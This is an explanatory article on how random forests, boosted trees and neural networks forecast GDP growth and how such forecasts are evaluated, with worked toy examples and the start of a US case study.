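# Random forests, boosted trees and neural networks for forecasting GDP growth

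## What GDP forecasts predict and how they are scored

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Real GDP is adjusted for price changes, so it rises only when output rises. GDP growth, the percentage change in real GDP, is the usual measure of how fast an economy is expanding. Central banks, finance ministries and investors forecast it because they want to know it well before the official figure is available.

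Most GDP forecasts come from linear statistical models and economists' judgement. Researchers have also tried three machine learning methods: random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees; boosted trees, which add up small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones; and neural networks, which pass data through layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions. How accurate each method is relative to the alternatives varies from one comparison to another. Some of this variation comes from the methods themselves, but a good deal of it comes from what the researchers chose to predict and how they scored the forecasts.

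### One quarter, several growth rates

Statistical offices publish GDP by quarter and express its growth in different ways. In an example from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, real GDP was 10,493.1 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2003 and 10,597.1 billion in the fourth. The second number divided by the first is 1.0099, so the economy grew by 1.0% at a quarterly rate. The annual rate is the growth that would result if the economy kept up that pace for four quarters. Here it is 4.0%, because 1.0099 to the fourth power is about 1.040. A third measure, the year-on-year rate, compares a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier.

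The United States reports quarterly growth at an annual rate, while Europe reports the plain quarterly rate, which can cause confusion (Econbrowser, *some economic data release conventions*, 2020). For the second quarter of 2026, Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.6% and employment up by 0.1%* (2026) put US growth at 0.4% over the previous quarter and 2.1% over a year earlier. BEA's headline figure for the same quarter was 1.5% at the time.

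The size of a forecast error depends on how growth is expressed. A miss of half a percentage point at a quarterly rate is a miss of about two points at an annual rate, so an American study using annualised rates can report errors four times as large as a European study using quarterly rates and be no less accurate. Year-on-year growth is roughly the sum of the last four quarterly rates, so neighbouring values share three of their four parts. The series therefore moves smoothly, and a forecaster looking one quarter ahead already knows most of what determines the next value.

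Official growth rates are usually seasonally adjusted, which removes the pattern that recurs every year. In BEA's example, spending on jewellery always falls in January, and the adjusted figure shows whether it fell by more or less than normal. For unadjusted series, the year-on-year rate is a common substitute, as BEA notes, because it compares each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier.

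### Late figures that keep changing

BEA issues its first, or "advance", estimate about 30 days after a quarter ends, a second at 60 days and a third at 90. It then updates the estimates every autumn and makes a larger revision about every five years (BEA, 2026). Eurostat publishes early estimates after about 30 and 45 days and fuller ones after about 65 and 110. Its first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 used data from 19 member states, which covered 96% of euro area GDP (Eurostat, *GDP up by 0.4% in the euro area*, 2026).

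The changes are sizeable relative to growth rates that are often only two or three per cent. Between 2000 and 2024, the US figure moved by an average of 0.52 points, at an annual rate, from the advance to the third estimate, though BEA finds that these revisions have shrunk over time. Later overhauls move it further. BEA (2023) put the average absolute revision from the advance to the latest available estimate at 1.2 points, though the early estimates got the direction of change right 95% of the time. The releases collected in BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026) show estimated growth for the last quarter of 2025 falling from 1.4% to 0.7% and then to 0.5% within seven weeks. On 25 November 2026, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the estimate for the third quarter of that year from 3.4% to 4.3%. A forecast of 3.4% would therefore have had no error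 against the October estimate and an error of 0.9 points against the November one.

Early estimates of GDP have different names depending on when they are made. *A Leading Indicator of Economic Activity*, by three statisticians at Spain's statistical office (García Carreira, López Fernández and Rodríguez Corrochano, 2026), calls an estimate a forecast when few or no official data for the period exist yet. A nowcast is made during the quarter or shortly after it ends. The statistical office publishes a flash estimate somewhat later, as an early version of the official figure that uses estimates in place of missing data. The forecast horizon, h, is the number of quarters ahead being forecast.

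On the day of that November revision, *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) cited a nowcast of 2.9% growth for the quarter then under way. The official estimate just published for the previous quarter was 4.3%. Both are annual rates, but the nowcast was a model's estimate from partial data.

### Few quarters, many predictors

Fifty years of quarterly data give 200 observations. Many countries have far fewer, and data from old quarters may be a poor guide to how the economy works now.

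Many predictors are available, including industrial production, retail sales, business surveys, interest rates and share prices. FRED-QD, a public database, holds about 250 US series. *Nowcasting GDP using machine learning methods* (Kant, Pick and de Winter, 2024) uses 83 monthly indicators to predict Dutch GDP growth from 1992 to 2018. Treating each month of a quarter as a separate predictor turns the 83 indicators into 249, but there are still only 108 quarters of GDP growth to predict.

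An ordinary linear regression with more predictors than observations can reproduce every past quarter exactly, even if the predictors have nothing to do with GDP. This is called overfitting, which means that the model fits accidents of the training data and then does badly on new data. Every method in this field, old or new, is partly a way of dealing with overfitting.

### The models to beat

The crudest benchmark is the average of past growth. The "same quarter last year" rule is nearly as crude and predicts that growth will equal its value four quarters earlier. It has no parameters to estimate, and it is a sensible benchmark mainly when the data still contain a seasonal pattern.

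An autoregression (AR) predicts growth from its own past. With one past quarter, the AR(1), the equation is

$$\hat{y}_{t} = c + \phi\, y_{t-1}$$

where $y_{t-1}$ is last quarter's growth and the data determine $c$ and $\phi$. An AR(4) uses four past quarters. An AR is cheap and often hard to beat in calm times, but nothing in it can register a collapse in retail sales last month.

Several linear models use monthly indicators to forecast quarterly GDP growth. A bridge equation first fills in the missing months of an indicator, such as industrial production, with a small time-series model, then uses a regression to link the indicator's quarterly average to GDP growth. Mixed-frequency regression, or MIDAS (mixed-data sampling), uses the monthly values without averaging them first. It either gives each month its own weight or makes the weights follow a smooth curve, which leaves fewer numbers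 to estimate.

Orders, jobs and sales tend to rise and fall together, so a dynamic factor model condenses many such indicators into a few common movements and predicts growth from them. Central banks use it so widely for nowcasting that Kant and colleagues treat it as the benchmark for their other methods. They average the nowcasts of 126 versions of the model, with different numbers of factors and lags.

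Penalised linear regression keeps all the predictors in one equation but makes large coefficients costly. The lasso, for instance, chooses the coefficients $\beta_j$ that minimise

$$\sum_t \Big(y_t - \beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j x_{j,t}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

The first term is the usual squared error. The second is the penalty, and a larger $\lambda$ sets more coefficients to exactly zero. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the coefficients, which shrinks them without dropping any, and the elastic net combines the two penalties. These methods are useful benchmarks because they handle hundreds of predictors without trees or networks. If a random forest beats an AR model but is only as accurate as the lasso, its gain may come from the extra data rather than its nonlinearity.

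Researchers also compare models with human forecasters, using as a benchmark the median forecast from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, or from the data company Bloomberg's survey of economists. How fair the comparison is depends on when each forecast is made. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses the Bloomberg survey to judge nowcasts by language models, reports that Bloomberg gathers its estimates in the final week before a release. By then the economists have seen nearly all the quarter's monthly data, so a model that uses data only up to mid-quarter has a harder task.

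### How a test imitates the past

A model's fit to the data used to build it is a poor guide to how well it forecasts, so researchers hold some quarters back. With 120 quarters, they might use the first 80 as the training sample, to estimate the model's coefficients or grow its trees. They would then use the next 20 as the validation sample, to choose settings such as $\lambda$ or the number of trees, and the last 20 as the test sample. Only errors in the test sample count as evidence of how well the model forecasts. If a researcher tries fifty settings and reports the one with the best test score, the test sample has become a second validation sample, and the score will overstate the model's accuracy.

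In practice, forecasters refit their models as data arrive, and most tests follow the same procedure. With an expanding window, the forecast for quarter 101 uses quarters 1 to 100, and the forecast for quarter 102 uses quarters 1 to 101. A rolling window stays the same length by dropping the oldest quarter as each new one is added, which helps if the economy has changed but hurts if data are scarce. Kant and colleagues use an expanding window and choose the lasso's penalty again for each forecast, using only the data in that window. Choosing it once on the full sample would let later quarters influence earlier forecasts.

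Besides keeping the data in time order, a test should account for publication delays and revisions. In mid-May, for example, a forecaster may have business surveys for April but industrial production only up to March. A pseudo-real-time test leaves out data that had not been published by the forecast date, but uses today's revised figures for the rest. A test on real-time vintages uses the figures as they stood on that date.

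Data revisions can change a forecast substantially. An economist using an AR(1) to forecast US growth at the start of March 2026 would have had to use the published figure of 1.4% for the previous quarter, which had been revised to 0.5% by May. Pseudo-real-time tests therefore tend to give models cleaner data than forecasters had at the time. Researchers must also choose whether to score forecasts against the first release of GDP or a later one, so two studies may use different targets.

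### Counting the errors

The forecast error $e_t$ is actual growth minus predicted growth. Over $T$ test quarters, the two usual summaries are the root mean squared error (RMSE) and the mean absolute error (MAE):

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t^2} \qquad\qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |e_t|$$

Both are in percentage points. To compare across countries or growth measures, researchers divide by the error of a benchmark:

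$$\text{relative RMSE} = \frac{\text{RMSE of the model}}{\text{RMSE of the benchmark}}$$

A relative RMSE of 0.90 means that the model's RMSE is 10% lower than the benchmark's. The ratio therefore depends on how accurate the benchmark is. For example, a model with an RMSE of 0.9 has a relative RMSE of 0.90 against an autoregressive (AR) model with an RMSE of 1.0, but 0.75 against a historical average with an RMSE of 1.2.

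Squaring the errors gives large misses so much weight that a single quarter can decide which model ranks first. In an invented example, two models are tested on 20 quarters, one of which falls in a crisis. Model A misses by 0.3 points in each ordinary quarter and by 8 points in the crisis. Model B misses by 0.6 points in each ordinary quarter and by 6 points in the crisis. Model B has the lower mean squared error, although it is less accurate in 19 of the 20 quarters.

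| | Model A | Model B | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE, all 20 quarters | 1.81 | 1.46 | 0.81 |
| RMSE, without the crisis quarter | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2.00 |
| MAE, all 20 quarters | 0.69 | 0.87 | 1.27 |

B has a clearly lower RMSE than A over the 20 quarters, but without the crisis quarter its RMSE is double A's. That quarter accounts for 97% of A's total squared error, so the other 19 hardly affect the result. A has the lower MAE even with the crisis included. A central bank that fears missing a recession might well prefer B, but the evidence that B handles crises better comes from a single quarter.

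### Telling skill from luck

The standard check is the Diebold-Mariano test. For each quarter it takes the difference between the two models' losses, here their squared errors:

$$d_t = e_{A,t}^2 - e_{B,t}^2 \qquad\qquad DM = \sqrt{T}\;\frac{\bar{d}}{\hat{\sigma}}$$

$\bar{d}$ is the average difference, and $\hat{\sigma}$ measures how much the differences vary, allowing for correlation between one quarter and the next. If the models are equally accurate on average, $\bar{d}$ should be near zero. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024) gives the conventional rule, which is to reject equal accuracy at the 5% level when DM is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

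In the invented example, $d_t$ is −0.27 in the 19 ordinary quarters and 28 in the crisis. Without a correction for serial correlation, the DM statistic is 0.83, well below the threshold for significance. One quarter can decide an RMSE ranking, but even a bigger crisis would not make the ranking significant, because $\hat{\sigma}$ grows along with $\bar{d}$ as the gap in that quarter grows, and the statistic levels off at about 1.

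Even without a crisis in the test period, small improvements are hard to detect. For the statistic to reach 1.96, $\bar{d}$ must be at least $1.96/\sqrt{T}$ times $\hat{\sigma}$, which is 44% of $\hat{\sigma}$ with 20 test quarters and 28% with 50. If one model's true RMSE is 10% below its rival's, the errors are normally distributed, and the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.8 because both tend to miss the same surprises, the expected statistic reaches 1.96 only after about 132 test quarters, or 33 years. Even then, the test would detect the difference only about half the time. An improvement of 30% would need about 18 quarters on the same assumptions. So 20 to 50 quarters can be enough to detect a very large advantage, but many reported differences are closer to 10%.

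Correlation over time further reduces the information in the sample. If each quarter's $d_t$ has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, and the correlation halves with each further quarter, the variance of the average triples and 50 quarters carry about as much information as 17 independent ones. Coroneo and Iacone show that the test loses power as this dependence grows, and that beyond a certain point it rejects equal accuracy too often when the forecasts are equally accurate. Naive benchmarks often cause such dependence because their errors tend to persist, so it can be harder to show that a model beats a poor benchmark than a good one. In Coroneo and Iacone's example, on euro area inflation, the test found no significant difference between an AR(1) and a constant forecast of 2%, although the AR(1) was more accurate at short horizons.

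Forecasts made several quarters ahead have overlapping errors. In small samples, the usual estimate of the variance can then be negative, which leaves no valid test statistic. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that this happens frequently. The test also loses power when two models differ in accuracy during only part of the sample, such as a crisis, according to *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024), and it may have no power if one model is more accurate in calm quarters and the other in turbulent ones.

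A failure to reject is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good. Kant and colleagues also warn that their expanding window may violate the test's assumptions, so they read a significant result as a sign of better forecasts without relying on the stated significance level.

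## How random forests, boosted trees and neural networks produce a forecast

Random forests, boosted trees and neural networks can use the same data table as a linear regression. Each row contains the predictors available in a past quarter and the GDP growth that followed. An algorithm fits a rule for predicting growth from these predictors, and the forecaster applies the rule to their latest values. To forecast h quarters ahead, researchers usually pair each quarter's predictors with growth h quarters later and fit a separate model for each horizon.

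This invented example has one predictor and six quarters, so it can be worked through by hand. The predictor is a business survey index, with higher values meaning better conditions. Growth is the quarterly rate one quarter after the survey.

| Survey index | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in the next quarter (%) | −1.0 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The best straight line through these points is growth = −3.6 + 0.0714 × index. The actual relationship bends, since growth rises by 1.3 points as the index goes from 40 to 50 but by only 0.5 points from 50 to 65.

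### Regression trees

Random forests and boosted trees both use regression trees. A regression tree sorts past quarters into groups, called leaves, by yes-or-no tests such as whether an index is below 47.5. Its forecast for a new quarter is the average growth of the past quarters in the same leaf.

To find the first test, the algorithm tries every predictor $j$ and every threshold $s$, and keeps the pair with the smallest squared errors. Muchisha, Tamara and colleagues (2021), in *Nowcasting Indonesia’s GDP Growth Using Machine Learning Algorithms*, write this as

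$$\min_{j,s}\left[\min_{c_1}\sum_{x_i\in R_1(j,s)}(y_i-c_1)^2+\min_{c_2}\sum_{x_i\in R_2(j,s)}(y_i-c_2)^2\right]$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the quarters on either side of the threshold, and the best $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the average growth in each group. The candidate thresholds are the midpoints between neighbouring values of the predictor, so the example has five. *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) describes this convention.

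| Threshold | Average growth below | Average growth above | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.5 | −1.00 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| **47.5** | **−0.70** | **0.575** | **0.33** |
| 52.5 | −0.37 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 57.5 | −0.15 | 0.75 | 1.42 |
| 62.5 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 1.99 |

The best split is at 47.5. The tree then forecasts −0.7 for any index below that threshold and 0.575 for any index above it.

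With more data, the algorithm repeats the search inside each group and stops when the groups reach a minimum size. Later splits apply only within their own group, so a tree can capture an effect that exists only in some conditions, such as credit costs that matter only when the survey is weak. A linear regression captures such an effect only if the researcher adds a term for it. If splitting continued until each leaf held one quarter, the tree would overfit by reproducing all six growth rates exactly, including their random variation.

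### Random forests

Single trees are unstable. One unusual quarter can move the first threshold, and that changes every split below it. A random forest reduces the problem by averaging many trees, each grown on a slightly different version of the data:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample, which means picking quarters at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original. Some quarters appear twice or more, and about a third do not appear at all.
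2. Grow a tree on that sample. At each split, consider only a random subset of the predictors.
3. Repeat both steps $B$ times and average the trees' forecasts, $\hat{y}(x)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}T_b(x)$.

Here are three possible bootstrap samples from the example, with a one-split tree for each. There is only one predictor, so step 2 leaves none out.

| Index values in the sample | Best threshold | Forecast below | Forecast above |
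|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 45, 45, 55, 60, 65 | 50 | −0.60 | 0.67 |
| 40, 40, 50, 55, 60, 60 | 45 | −1.00 | 0.55 |
| 45, 45, 50, 50, 55, 65 | 47.5 | −0.40 | 0.475 |

The average of the three trees is −0.67 below 45, −0.15 between 45 and 47.5, 0.14 between 47.5 and 50, and 0.56 above 50. This three-tree forest rises in smaller steps than the single tree, which had one large jump. With hundreds of trees, the steps become even smaller.

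Averaging helps most when the trees differ. If each tree's forecast has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average is

$$\rho\sigma^2+\frac{1-\rho}{B}\sigma^2$$

Adding trees shrinks only the second term. If the correlation between trees is 0.8, a forest of any size keeps at least 80% of a single tree's variance, and if it is 0.4, the forest keeps at least 40%. Random forests use random subsets of predictors to lower this correlation. Without them, one strong predictor would supply the first split in nearly every tree, and the trees would be very similar.

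Drawing single quarters at random also breaks up the order of the data, which matters because neighbouring quarters are related. The usual remedy, described by Chu and Qureshi (2021) in *Comparing Out-of-Sample Performance of Machine Learning Methods…*, is a block bootstrap, which draws runs of consecutive quarters. It preserves the order within each block but not where two blocks meet.

A forest has few settings, mainly the number of predictors to try at each split and the minimum leaf size. Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu (2019), in *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests*, give the standard defaults as a third of the predictors and five observations. In *LGB+*, Goulet Coulombe (2026) grows 500 trees on US data, each using 75% of the quarters. The number of trees needs little tuning, because adding more steadies the average without fitting the training data more closely.

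### Boosted trees

Boosting fits its trees in sequence, each to the errors left by those before it. The survey *Machine Learning Advances for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) sets out the procedure for squared errors, which in essence is:

1. Start with average growth as the forecast for every quarter, $F_0=\bar{y}$.
2. Compute the residuals, $u_t=y_t-F_{m-1}(x_t)$.
3. Fit a small tree $h_m$ to the residuals.
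4. Add a fraction $\nu$ of that tree to the forecast, $F_m(x)=F_{m-1}(x)+\nu\,h_m(x)$, and return to step 2.

The fraction $\nu$ is the learning rate. In the example, average growth is 0.15, so the residuals are −1.15, −0.55, 0.15, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.65. The best single split is again at 47.5, and the average residual is −0.85 below it and 0.425 above it. With a learning rate of 0.1, the forecast becomes 0.15 − 0.085 = 0.065 below the threshold and 0.15 + 0.0425 = 0.1925 above it.

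This small move lowers the sum of squared errors from 2.50 to 2.08. The next four trees split at the same place and bring the two forecasts to −0.20 and 0.32. By then the largest remaining error is at an index of 40, so the sixth tree splits at 42.5. Boosting builds a staircase gradually, adding a step wherever the remaining errors are largest.

If boosting continues for long enough, the fitted step function passes through every training point. The number of trees therefore matters much more than in a forest, and researchers usually stop adding them when the error on a validation sample no longer falls. A lower learning rate requires more trees but limits how much each one can add to overfitting. The 2020 survey recommends a rate between 0.1 and 0.2. Tree depth is also important because trees with a single split each use one predictor, so their sum cannot represent an effect that depends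 on two predictors at once, while deeper trees can.

Chu and Qureshi describe two protections against overfitting that XGBoost, a popular implementation, adds to boosting. It penalises complex trees, and it can use a random subset of predictors for each tree. One form of the penalty shrinks the leaf values. In the example, the two residuals below 47.5 add up to −1.70, and ordinary boosting divides by two to get −0.85. With a penalty of 1, XGBoost divides by three and gets −0.57. The effect is greatest in leaves with few quarters, where an average is least reliable. LightGBM, another implementation, groups predictor values into bins so it has fewer thresholds to try.

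### Feed-forward networks

A feed-forward network computes several weighted sums of the predictors, bends each one with a nonlinear function, and takes a weighted sum of the results. With one layer of $J$ hidden units, the forecast is

$$h_j=S\Big(b_j+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_{ji}x_i\Big),\qquad \hat{y}=c+\sum_{j=1}^{J}v_jh_j$$

The bending function $S$ is called the activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $S(a)=\max(0,a)$, which replaces negative values with zero. Older networks often use the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Without an activation function, the network would reduce to a linear regression. Deeper networks feed the hidden units of one layer into another before computing the forecast.

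Two ReLU units are enough for the example. Networks train more easily when their inputs are on a similar scale, so let $z$ be the index minus 50, divided by 10. One network that fits the six quarters is

$$h_1=\max(0,z),\qquad h_2=\max(0,-z),\qquad \hat{y}=0.3+0.35h_1-1.3h_2$$

An index of 40 gives $z=-1$, so $h_1$ is 0, $h_2$ is 1 and the forecast is −1.0. An index of 60 gives $z=1$ and a forecast of 0.65, while actual growth was 0.7. The network's forecasts form two straight lines that meet at an index of 50, and they are within 0.05 points of all six actual growth rates.

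The weights come from gradient descent. Training starts from random weights, measures the average squared error $L$, and moves each weight a small distance in the direction that reduces the error:

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The backpropagation algorithm computes these derivatives one layer at a time, starting from the output. Suppose the weight on $h_2$ were −1.0 instead of −1.3. The forecasts for the two weakest quarters would then be 0.3 and 0.2 points too high, and the derivative would be 0.13. With a step size $\eta$ of 0.5, the weight would move to −1.07. Further steps would bring it towards −1.32, the best value if the other weights stay fixed. In practice, every step changes all the weights, and methods such as Adam, which Chu and Qureshi use, adjust the step size for each weight.

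A linear regression normally has one best set of coefficients, but a network's error has many local minima, which are points where every small change makes the fit worse. The starting point affects where training ends, so two runs on identical data can give different forecasts. In *GDP nowcasting with artificial neural networks*, Németh and Hadházi (2023) therefore train each network from 30 random starts and combine the results into one nowcast. As in a random forest, averaging removes much of the variation between runs but none of the error they share.

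Networks have more settings than forests: the number of layers and units, the activation function, the step size, how long to train, and the strength of any protection against overfitting. Quarterly data leave few observations for choosing these settings. In each window, Chu and Qureshi train on 45 quarters and tune the settings on the next 15.

### Networks with a memory

A feed-forward network treats last month's survey and last year's survey as two unrelated inputs. A recurrent network reads the data in order and carries a summary, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The simplest kind is hard to train because an early input's effect on the forecast is multiplied by the same weight at every later step. Over 18 months, a weight of 0.8 shrinks that effect to 2% of its original size, and a weight of 1.2 multiplies it by 27. The gradients used in training vanish or explode in the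 same way, so the network fails to learn effects that appear after long delays.

The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a second store, the cell state $c_t$, and three gates that control it. Each gate is a set of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the new data $x_t$ and the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t&=\sigma(W_fx_t+U_fh_{t-1}+b_f) &&\text{forget gate}\\
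i_t&=\sigma(W_ix_t+U_ih_{t-1}+b_i) &&\text{input gate}\\
o_t&=\sigma(W_ox_t+U_oh_{t-1}+b_o) &&\text{output gate}\\
p_t&=\tanh(W_px_t+U_ph_{t-1}+b_p) &&\text{proposed new content}\\
c_t&=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot p_t\\
h_t&=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ means multiplying element by element. If a cell holds 0.5, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.3 and the proposed content is −0.6, the cell's new value is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × (−0.6) = 0.27. The forecast is a weighted sum of the elements of the final hidden state.

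The cell state can hold information for many steps because it changes mainly by addition. After eight steps, a forget gate that stays at 0.9 preserves 43% of an entry, compared with 0.4% for a gate that stays at 0.5. The gates depend on the data, so the network can retain a shock for a long time in some conditions and drop it quickly in others. This helps only if old data contain information about current GDP growth that recent data do not.

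### Outside the range of past data

Now suppose the survey index falls to 25, far below 40, its lowest value in the six quarters. The table compares the models' forecasts at 25 and at 40. It includes a second network, $\hat{y}=-0.3+1.1\tanh(0.6+1.3z)$, which fits all six quarters to within 0.14 points.

| Model | Forecast at 40 | Forecast at 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Single tree with one split | −0.70 | −0.70 |
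| Forest of three trees | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Boosted trees, after very many steps | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Straight line | −0.74 | −1.81 |
| Network with tanh | −0.96 | −1.39 |
| Network with ReLU | −1.00 | −2.95 |

The six quarters cannot show which forecast is right. The differences come from the shape that each model takes where it has no data.

The limit on a forest is strict. Zhang and colleagues point out that every forest forecast is a weighted average of growth rates in the training data, with weights $w_i$ that are never negative and add up to one. Therefore

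$$\min_i y_i\;\le\;\hat{y}(x)=\sum_i w_i(x)\,y_i\;\le\;\max_i y_i$$

A forest cannot forecast a deeper recession than the worst one in its training data, however bad the indicators are. This limit has mattered in forecasts for China and Uzbekistan, where growth moved outside its past range. It would matter even more for a model of the level of GDP, which reaches new highs most of the time. *Automated univariate time series forecasting with regression trees* (2026) gives an example of a tree that repeats the same value for all eight future periods of a rising series. Using growth rates removes most of the trend, so the limit matters mainly in unusual booms and slumps.

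Forecasts from boosted trees also stay constant once a predictor moves outside its observed range, because every threshold lies between two observed values. But they can go outside the range of past growth, because boosting adds up the effects of different predictors. Suppose that growth was 1.0 in normal quarters, −0.5 when only the survey was weak and −0.5 when only credit was tight. Boosting with one-split trees would eventually subtract 1.5 points for each problem, and would forecast −2.0 if both occurred. A forest could not forecast growth below −0.5. The lower forecast may be more accurate, but it depends on the assumption that the two effects add up.

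Neural networks extrapolate beyond the training data in a direction that depends on the activation function. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, show that ReLU networks become almost perfectly linear soon after they leave the training range. They proved this for very wide networks with one hidden layer and found the same pattern in experiments with other sizes. Linear extrapolation is correct if the true relationship is linear and the training data cover every direction in which the predictors might move. The second condition is hard to meet in GDP forecasting, because a crisis often brings a combination of indicators that has not occurred before.

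If the true relationship is curved, a network can extrapolate badly beyond its training data. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks on the curve $x^2$ between −3 and 3. A ReLU network extends its slope at the edge of that range, which gives about 27 at $x=6$, where the true value is 36. A network with sigmoid units, which are S-shaped like tanh, levels off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. An LSTM must also level off, because each element of its hidden state stays between −1 and 1. Rocha and colleagues also discuss experiments in which networks with many inputs drifted towards a constant close to the best forecast that ignores the inputs. Such a constant can look plausible, so a forecaster may not notice that the model no longer responds to the data.

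One remedy is to combine the trees with a linear model. Zhang and colleagues fit a lasso regression first and then a forest to its residuals. In the example, fitting the ordinary straight line and then a one-split tree to its residuals would give a forecast of −2.1 at 25. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) mentions another option, which is to put a linear equation in each leaf. The line through the two quarters below 47.5 gives a forecast of −2.8. Both methods can forecast growth outside the range of past values, but they share the linear model's risk of continuing a trend that does not hold.

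### Why trees are wasteful for straight lines

Trees also have difficulty fitting a straight line within the range of the data. An intercept and a slope describe the line exactly, but a tree has to approximate it with a series of flat steps. More steps follow the line more closely, but each step is then an average of fewer quarters, which makes it less reliable.

A simple case shows the cost. Suppose that growth depends on one predictor along a straight line, the predictor's values are spread evenly, and the noise has the same variance as the signal. A tree with $k$ leaves of equal width and $n$ quarters has an average squared error, as a share of the noise variance, of roughly

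$$\frac{1}{k^2}+\frac{k}{n}$$

The first term is the error from using flat steps, and the second is the error in estimating their heights. With 100 quarters of data, six leaves minimize the total error, at about 8.8%. A linear regression on the same data has an error of 2%. With two predictors, a single tree that needed six steps for each predictor would have 36 leaves, with fewer than three quarters per leaf on average.

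Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021) prove in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models* that a large class of single-tree algorithms has a much larger error than the best possible method when the outcome is a sum of smooth effects from a few predictors. Forests reduce this problem by averaging the step-shaped predictions of many trees, and boosting reduces it by using separate trees for separate effects, but neither removes it.

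Goulet Coulombe ran simulations with six predictors and noise that had twice the variance of the signal. The table shows the share of variation in new data that each method explained. A perfect model would explain about 0.33.

| True relationship | Training observations | Linear regression | Random forest | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 250 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Straight lines | 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
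| Jumps and U-shapes | 250 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Jumps and U-shapes | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

With 250 observations, about as many as the quarters in a long US sample, the forest loses about a fifth of the explained variation and LightGBM almost a third when the true relationship is linear. Both more than double the explained variation when the relationship has many jumps and curves. Much of what predicts macroeconomic series is close to linear, especially their own recent values. Goulet Coulombe says it is a familiar experience to give a forest many predictors and see the forest lose to an autoregression with four lags. One response, which Goulet Coulombe uses, is to include linear steps alongside the trees in boosting.

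### Many weights, few quarters

Networks can represent a straight line easily, but they have a great many weights to estimate. With $n$ inputs and one layer of $J$ hidden units, the number is

$$(n+1)J+(J+1)$$

The two-unit network in the example has seven weights for six quarters, so its close fit is no evidence that it would forecast well. Muchisha and colleagues have 95 inputs and at most 40 training quarters. A network with five hidden units would need 486 weights for those data. Goulet Coulombe's network has three layers of 400 units, so it has more than 320,000 weights, not counting those that connect the inputs to the first layer.

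An LSTM has four times as many weights as a simple recurrent layer of the same size, because its three gates and its proposal for new memory content each have their own weights. With 134 monthly indicators and ten hidden units, that is 5,800 weights instead of 1,450. Németh and Hadházi note that the extra weights make networks with gates more prone to overfitting, and that they usually need more training data.

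How badly a network overfits depends on its training as well as its number of weights, because training can restrict what the weights do. A penalty on large weights shrinks them, as in ridge regression or the lasso. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, so the network cannot depend on any one of them. Goulet Coulombe drops 20% of units. Early stopping ends training when the error on a validation sample starts to rise.

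Németh and Hadházi begin each network with a layer that compresses the indicators into a few combinations, and they apply a lasso penalty to that layer. They have 200 training quarters and hold back eight quarters to decide when to stop training. One unusual year can change the stopping point when the validation sample is this small, but a larger sample would leave fewer quarters for estimating the weights.

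## United States: tree ensembles and deep networks on 224 predictors

Chu and Qureshi forecast the quarterly growth rate of US GDP one to four quarters ahead with ten methods. Unlike most comparisons, theirs also varies the predictors. Their working paper appeared in October 2021 and the revised article in *Computational Economics* in December 2023. In both versions, tree ensembles (random forests and boosted trees) can beat neural networks, and a small linear model with one well-chosen indicator can match or beat both. The versions differ on when methods that use all the predictors beat the lasso.

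### Three sets of predictors

The data are the January 2021 edition of FRED-QD and run from 1959 to 2020. Chu and Qureshi dropped 23 of the 248 series, including mortgage rates and several house price indices, because each had more than 50 missing quarters at the start. This left GDP and the 224 predictors that form the first set. Every model also received the latest quarter's GDP growth.

The second set contains nine of the 224 series. Chu and Qureshi chose them by partial distance correlation, which measures how closely a series moves with GDP growth, linearly or not, after allowing for other variables. The nine are total private investment, fixed investment, business-sector output with and without farms, manufacturing and trade sales, and four measures of industrial production. Most are closely related to GDP. Investment is part of GDP, and business output makes up about three-quarters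 of it. A series that moves closely with GDP in the same quarter can still be a poor predictor of GDP in the next quarter.

The working paper has one list of nine for the whole period, which suggests that the selection used all the data up to 2020. If so, forecasts for the 1980s benefited from later information.

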